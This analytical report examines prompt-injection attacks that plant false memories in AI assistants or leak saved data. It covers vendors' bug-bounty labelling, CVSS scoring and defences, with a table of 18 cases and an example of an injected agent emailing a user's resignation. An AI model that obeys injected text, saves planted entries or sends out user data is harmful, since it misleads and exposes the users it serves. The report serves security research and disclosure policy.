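OpenAI's safety programme has paid little so far. Within days of the launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* cited two rewarded reports on Bugcrowd, with an average payment of $500. By about June 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the programme had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The post dates the programme's start to July 2025, so some of these rewards may come from a private phase before the public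 launch.

The security programme has been much busier. It had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, about a dozen a month, between April 2023 and the launch of the safety programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Its payments were usually modest too. Quinn gives a recent average of $590.95, at a time when the maximum was $100,000. The safety programme's low average therefore doesn't show that OpenAI undervalues safety reports in particular.

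According to the forum post, the most likely explanation for the small number of rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. The other two possibilities it lists are that few people know about the programme and that OpenAI is interpreting the rules strictly to save money. Robustness is a doubtful explanation for memory, because GPT-5.5 readily saved planted entries when Pulipaka and colleagues tested it. But OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has submitted a planted memory.

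The post argues that the programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too narrow. It proposes making nearly any flaw eligible if it could cause substantial harm and was not simply the user's mistake. It also calls for examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons. Even one published decision about a planted preference would greatly clarify what OpenAI means by a harmful action.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) similarly object that most companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and that the few programmes that accept them require confidentiality agreements and grade severity by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

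Their case for wider scope doesn't apply directly to memory, because a jailbreak usually helps the user, while a memory injection harms the user. Their proposals for handling disputes are more relevant. They want companies to publish their severity criteria and, ideally, let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A researcher whose memory report was rejected could then appeal instead of publishing the attack and hoping the company reconsiders.

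## What decided the label, the fix and who carries the risk

The table compares 18 reports about the memory of AI assistants. Four describe attacks that leaked stored information without planting anything, and are included for comparison. The table gives the publication date where the date of a report is unclear.

| Date | Company | Route to the memory | Harm shown | Label | Fix on record | Reward |
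|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Document, image or web page | False facts | Model-safety issue | None for the write | Not known |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Web page or document | Conversations copied to an attacker | Not published | Image leak closed in the apps | Not known |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | No write; pasted code | Age range and postal code leaked | Not applicable | Not known | Not known |
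| Dec 2024 | Google | Document, delayed tool invocation | False facts | Abuse risk, low likelihood and impact | None announced | Not known |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI | Comment on a web page | Private data leaked with each reply | Not published | None for the write | Not known |
| Apr 2025 | Google | Web page that adds to search history | Saved information leaked | Abuse risk | Model rolled back | Paid |
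| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Link with a prompt filled in | Lasting change to answers | Not published | Automatic submission restricted | Not known |
| Apr 2025 | Google | No write; browsing tool | Saved information leaked | Abuse risk | Browsing leak closed | Paid |
| May 2025 | Windsurf | Hostile text in a project | Data leaked in later sessions | Not published | None on record | Not known |
| Aug 2025 | Google | Phone notification | False name saved, devices controlled | Not published | Classifier improved | Not known |
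| Sept 2025 | OpenAI | Shared file | Email stolen, medical history altered | Not published | Links reportedly restricted | Not known |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Forged web request | Attacker's code added to a script | Not published | None announced | Not known |
| Oct 2025 | Anthropic | No write; file upload | Past chats copied to an attacker | Model-safety issue, then in scope | Upload check in Cowork | Not known |
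| Late 2025 | Microsoft | Document | False facts, passwords leaked | Information disclosure | Write and leak | Paid |
| Dec 2025 | Microsoft | Web page | Account data stolen, misleading advice | Information disclosure | Patched in August 2026 | Not known |
| 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Code) | Installation script | Insecure coding advice | User responsibility, in effect | Memory removed from the system prompt | Not known |
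| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Image | False facts | Safety issue | None announced | Not known |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | No write; web links | Personal details leaked | Already known internally | Link-following removed | None |

### Leaks, code and user action

Seven of these reports have no public label, and five of the seven went to OpenAI. Any explanation of the labels therefore rests mostly on reports to Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

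The best predictor of the label is whether private data left the account. Four of the eleven labelled reports showed only false entries or bad advice, and no company called any of them a security vulnerability. The other seven showed a leak. Microsoft published two of those as vulnerabilities, Anthropic accepted one after first rejecting it, and Google paid for two. All three known payments went to researchers who had demonstrated a leak.

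Two reports fit this pattern badly. OpenAI's programme judged Schwartzman's report not applicable even though the attack leaked personal details, and Anthropic initially rejected the file-upload report. Google used the abuse label whether or not data leaked, so the leak seems to have affected the payment and the repair but not the label. Microsoft fixed its memory writes before the font leak, but it had already received the report of the combined attack, so this order doesn't show that it cared about integrity alone.

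Security companies also seem to worry more about leaks. Tenable rated the leak of Gemini's saved information high but rated the memory write in ChatGPT medium, even though an attacker could use that write to leak the user's memories.

OpenAI's bounty rules suggest another explanation, that companies treat flaws in ordinary code as vulnerabilities but don't treat failures of the model that way. Three attacks reached memory through ordinary code: Tenable's prefilled link, LayerX's forged request and Cisco's installation script. OpenAI has not published a label for the link or the forged request. Contrary to this explanation, Anthropic held users responsible for vetting the package that carried the script. The companies also accepted the file-upload leak in Claude and the font leak in Copilot, even though both relied on misleading the model.

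The explanation better accounts for how quickly OpenAI responded. OpenAI began rolling out a fix for the prefilled link within a week, but after it first replied to Tenable's report about web comments, Tenable recorded about ten weeks without a response. Tenable rated the link as more severe, though, which may also have sped up the fix.

Flaws in code are hard to separate from data leaks, because data always leaves through software, such as an image loader or a network filter, that engineers can repair whatever the model does. A leak report therefore usually gives them something to patch, which is less obvious when the report is about a false fact.

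When Google rated the false memory in Gemini unlikely, it cited the need for the user to cooperate. Google says its abuse rules also let the reward panel pay less for flaws that require "unusual user interaction". But Rehberger's two ChatGPT attacks in 2024 required much the same of the victim, and OpenAI treated them differently. The leak through Gemini's search history needed at least as many steps as the false memory, and Google paid a reward for it. Microsoft rated several Copilot flaws Critical although each needed some user interaction.

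What the user agreed to may matter more than whether they acted. In Claude Code, the user approved the exact command that did the damage. Someone who asks for a summary of a document has not agreed to any change in what the assistant stores about them.

### Scoring a false memory

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage that would do.

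A hostile web page might plant an entry in an assistant's memory when a user asks for a summary of the page. The attacker works over the network, needs no account and can expect the attack to work repeatedly, but the user has to ask for the summary. The damage stays within the assistant's "scope" because FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, counts a database used by only one application as part of that application.

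CVSS assigns a weight to each of these choices: 0.85 for a network attack, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for needing no privileges and 0.62 for needing a user's action. With the formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, this gives:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place.

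| Harm | Impact | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity low | 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412 | 4.248 | 4.3 |
| Integrity high | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 6.430 | 6.5 |
| Confidentiality high, integrity low | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.78) = 4.217 | 7.052 | 7.1 |

Under CVSS, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. A false memory scores 4.3 if the assessor considers the loss of integrity low and 6.5 if they consider it high, so it is medium either way. Adding a serious leak moves even the milder case into the high range.

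The formula gives confidentiality and integrity the same weights, so a serious leak that altered nothing would also score 6.5. Any tendency to score leaks higher must come from the assessor, who may readily call a stolen conversation a serious loss but hesitate to say the same of a false memory.

The definitions leave room for that hesitation. Under FIRST's specification, integrity loss is low if the attacker can change only a limited amount of data or does not control the consequences. It is high if the attacker can change everything the component protects, or if changing part of it has a direct, serious consequence. A triager could choose low because a planted entry is short and nobody knows what the assistant will do with it. A researcher could reply that Rehberger added dozens of memories to ChatGPT and deleted the rest, which is close to complete control of one user's record.

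Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents that retrieved a planted memory usually took the action the attacker wanted, which gives some support to the higher rating. This is good evidence about agents that act by themselves, but weaker evidence about a chat assistant, because its user can ignore bad advice.

Most published demonstrations planted harmless facts, such as a fondness for ice cream. FIRST tells assessors to assume the "reasonable worst case", limited to outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. If the same flaw would also let an attacker save a false drug allergy, a triager should not base the score on the harmless example, though a low score might otherwise be reasonable.

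The assessor's ratings of complexity and scope can also change the score. If an attack does not work reliably, the assessor may rate its complexity as high, which lowers the two integrity scores to 3.1 and 5.3. An assessor could argue for that rating with Rehberger's image attack on Claude, which worked in five of ten runs. It would be harder to argue for with ZombieAgent, because Radware sent OpenAI an improved version that it said worked every time. If a planted memory made the assistant change something in a separate service, the assessor could mark the scope as changed. An attack with a high integrity loss would then score 7.4, even if it leaked nothing.

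CVSS also has no base metric for how long an altered memory record keeps affecting answers. FIRST leaves the number of customers and their financial losses out of the score too, although Google considers both when it rates abuse reports.

OWASP has proposed a supplement for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the latest draft in March. OWASP lists memory and context manipulation among the system's core risks because it can affect an agent's later decisions and is hard to detect. One example is a poisoned entry that stays in use because the memory store has no expiry dates.

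According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it using ten factors that can amplify the risk. The organisation that uses the AI makes the adjustment, so the resulting score would not bind the company that receives a bug report. AIVSS also requires a published CVE, so it cannot currently be applied to most planted memories.

A simpler proposal, from tianpan.co, is for bounty programmes to write their severity levels in plain language. It rates as critical both the theft of other customers' data and attacker instructions that persist across sessions. This would settle the rating for a planted instruction, but the proposal is less clear about a planted fact.

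### Four places to intervene

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. A planted memory can involve both, because the memory tool is a sink when the assistant saves the entry, and the entry is a source whenever the assistant loads it. A company can therefore intervene before the assistant saves the entry, reduce the entry's authority, block data the entry causes the assistant to send out, or find and delete the entry later.

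Asking the user before each save requires a click and some attention, so the question works best if it appears only when a conversation contains outside content.

A ban on memory writes after the assistant has read untrusted content doesn't depend on the user's attention. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's David C recommends a more general rule that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. A stranger has no right to edit the user's saved memories, so the assistant could not edit them either while the stranger's document was in the chat. It also could not save a flight time from an email it had just read, even if the user asked.

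Such a ban also has to cover every route to the memory. ChatGPT did not use memory in a chat after using a connector, but Radware reached the memory through a shared file. If an assistant compiles memories in the background from old chats that contain outside documents, a ban on calling the memory tool will not stop it from saving something it finds there.

Training and filters are less disruptive, but they don't guarantee protection. Rehberger reported on Embrace The Red that his attack text for ChatGPT stopped working in July 2024 and that he then found a way around whatever had changed.

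Anthropic reduced the authority of memories when it took them out of Claude Code's system prompt. The model may now follow a user's real preferences less faithfully, and the change protects less against false facts than against commands. *Bad Memory in Agents*, which tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, found it hard to use outside content to make an agent overwrite its memory. But malicious text already in the memory files reliably affected current and later sessions, though success varied by system and goal. This suggests that it's better to keep malicious text out of memory than to rely on the model to distrust it later.

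That study included GPT-5.5, which had saved nearly every planted entry in one of the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. Resistance to memory writes therefore probably depends on the product's design as well as the model.

Exits are easier to close with fixed rules because software can check whether an address appears in an independent index of public pages without understanding the address. Willison notes that the similar rule in Claude's web tool reliably blocked simple leaks, though Anthropic's exception for links on pages let Paul through. Recognising a false memory is harder because software would have to know, for example, whether the user is really allergic to penicillin. OpenAI's March post similarly compares filtering incoming text to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

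Fixed rules can control what an assistant saves to memory as well as what data it sends out. For example, software can record whether a conversation contains outside content and, once it does, refuse to save anything more. The main difference is that users give up more with the memory rule. Few people want an assistant to put private data into a web address, but many want it to remember something from a document.

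Exit rules still make browsing less useful, and attackers have repeatedly found gaps in them. They also leave the injection in place. Techzine reports that Google stopped Gemini from displaying certain links after an earlier attack, but took no further steps against delayed tool invocation because there was no longer a known way to get data out. Rehberger then used the same technique to plant memories, which did not require getting any data out. OpenAI may have made a similar choice with ZombieAgent. Radware did not describe the repair, but Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* says that OpenAI restricted links from emails. If so, the repair would not have stopped Radware from altering the medical history.

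Audit and deletion help with whatever gets past the other defences. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. He notes that attackers often have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. Auditing takes staff time and creates a large store of private conversations that itself needs protection. Deletion is easy if the product records where each entry came from, because the user can then remove everything that came from one bad document. But deleting an entry cannot undo a decision that someone has already made because of it.

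### Who should carry the remaining risk

Companies can fairly argue that nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C thinks it will remain a residual risk that no product can remove, and Tenable expects no systematic fix soon. OpenAI is somewhat more hopeful in its March post, predicting that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but adding that using one won't always be feasible or affordable.

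If the weakness is general, companies may protect more people by improving the model than by dealing with reports one at a time. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then used such attacks to train a more resistant agent. If a triager sends a memory report to the model team, that team may therefore be able to reduce many kinds of attack at once.

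Companies can also argue that an attacker who plants a memory misuses a working feature, since the memory tool is supposed to save what the model sends it. They can add that users can inspect their saved memories. This second argument is better than it may seem, because often only the user knows whether an entry is true; an engineer at OpenAI can't tell, for example, whether somebody prefers a certain airline.

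Researchers mostly accept that injection will persist, but they object to how companies have designed their products. ChatGPT's memory was on by default, as Rehberger noted on Embrace The Red, and OpenAI let the model save entries without asking the user. Language models don't require either choice. David C agrees with the companies that developers cannot make the model safe. He argues that they should therefore use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is too great.

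Google can call a planted memory misuse and still be responsible for adding the missing protection, because it defines an abuse risk as one that arises when a product lacks sufficient guardrails.

Rehberger also discusses the word "safety" on Embrace The Red, comparing AI agents with self-driving cars. Problems on the road are mostly accidents because adversaries don't usually try to make cars crash, whereas agents face people who adapt their attacks to them. A low failure rate is less reassuring for an agent, because attackers can look for the remaining failures and exploit them repeatedly.

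The argument about inspection is the weakest in practice. According to LayerX, its forged request changed ChatGPT's memory without the user's knowledge. Rehberger warned on Embrace The Red that hidden instructions may become harder to notice as assistants handle longer texts. Researchers tend to assume that people rarely check their saved memories, which is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a measurement.

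OpenAI's March post recommends that developers ask what controls a human would have in the agent's position, and put those in place. Most people would expect a human assistant to check with a client before changing the client's file because of a stranger's letter. By that standard, the researchers are right about the memory write, though the companies are also right that they cannot guarantee a model will never be misled by injected text.

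### How the risk moves

A company's security team can pass a report of a planted memory to the model team by calling it a safety issue, as OpenAI did in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026. The model team can make the attack less likely to work, but it usually cannot promise a fix by a set date. tianpan.co warns that AI teams may dismiss such reports as expected behaviour, and that researchers then stop sending them. It recommends holding the AI team to the same deadlines as the security team, but for adding a practical safeguard rather than retraining the model.

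Each team can do its own job properly and still leave attackers able to write to memory. Product security blocks the route by which data leaves, the model team trains against the attack, and neither adds a confirmation step before a memory is saved because each regards the remaining problem as the other's. OpenAI's two bounty teams can now transfer reports to each other, which may help if one of them controls the memory tool.

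Business customers carry part of the remaining risk. Microsoft gives them logs and search queries, but their own staff have to investigate. They also have little control over the personal accounts that employees use at work. LayerX points out that a planted memory follows a ChatGPT account across home and work computers, so an employee could pick one up at home and then use the same account to write company code the next day. Cisco notes that liability for agents raises new questions for both the companies that develop them and those that deploy them.

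In its post on Atlas, OpenAI advises individual users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions. The advice is sensible, but it asks people to prevent attacks they usually cannot see. When something goes wrong, the user may find an odd sentence in their memories, with nothing to show which document it came from or what else that document changed. It would be much more reasonable to expect users to check their memories if each entry showed its source and date.
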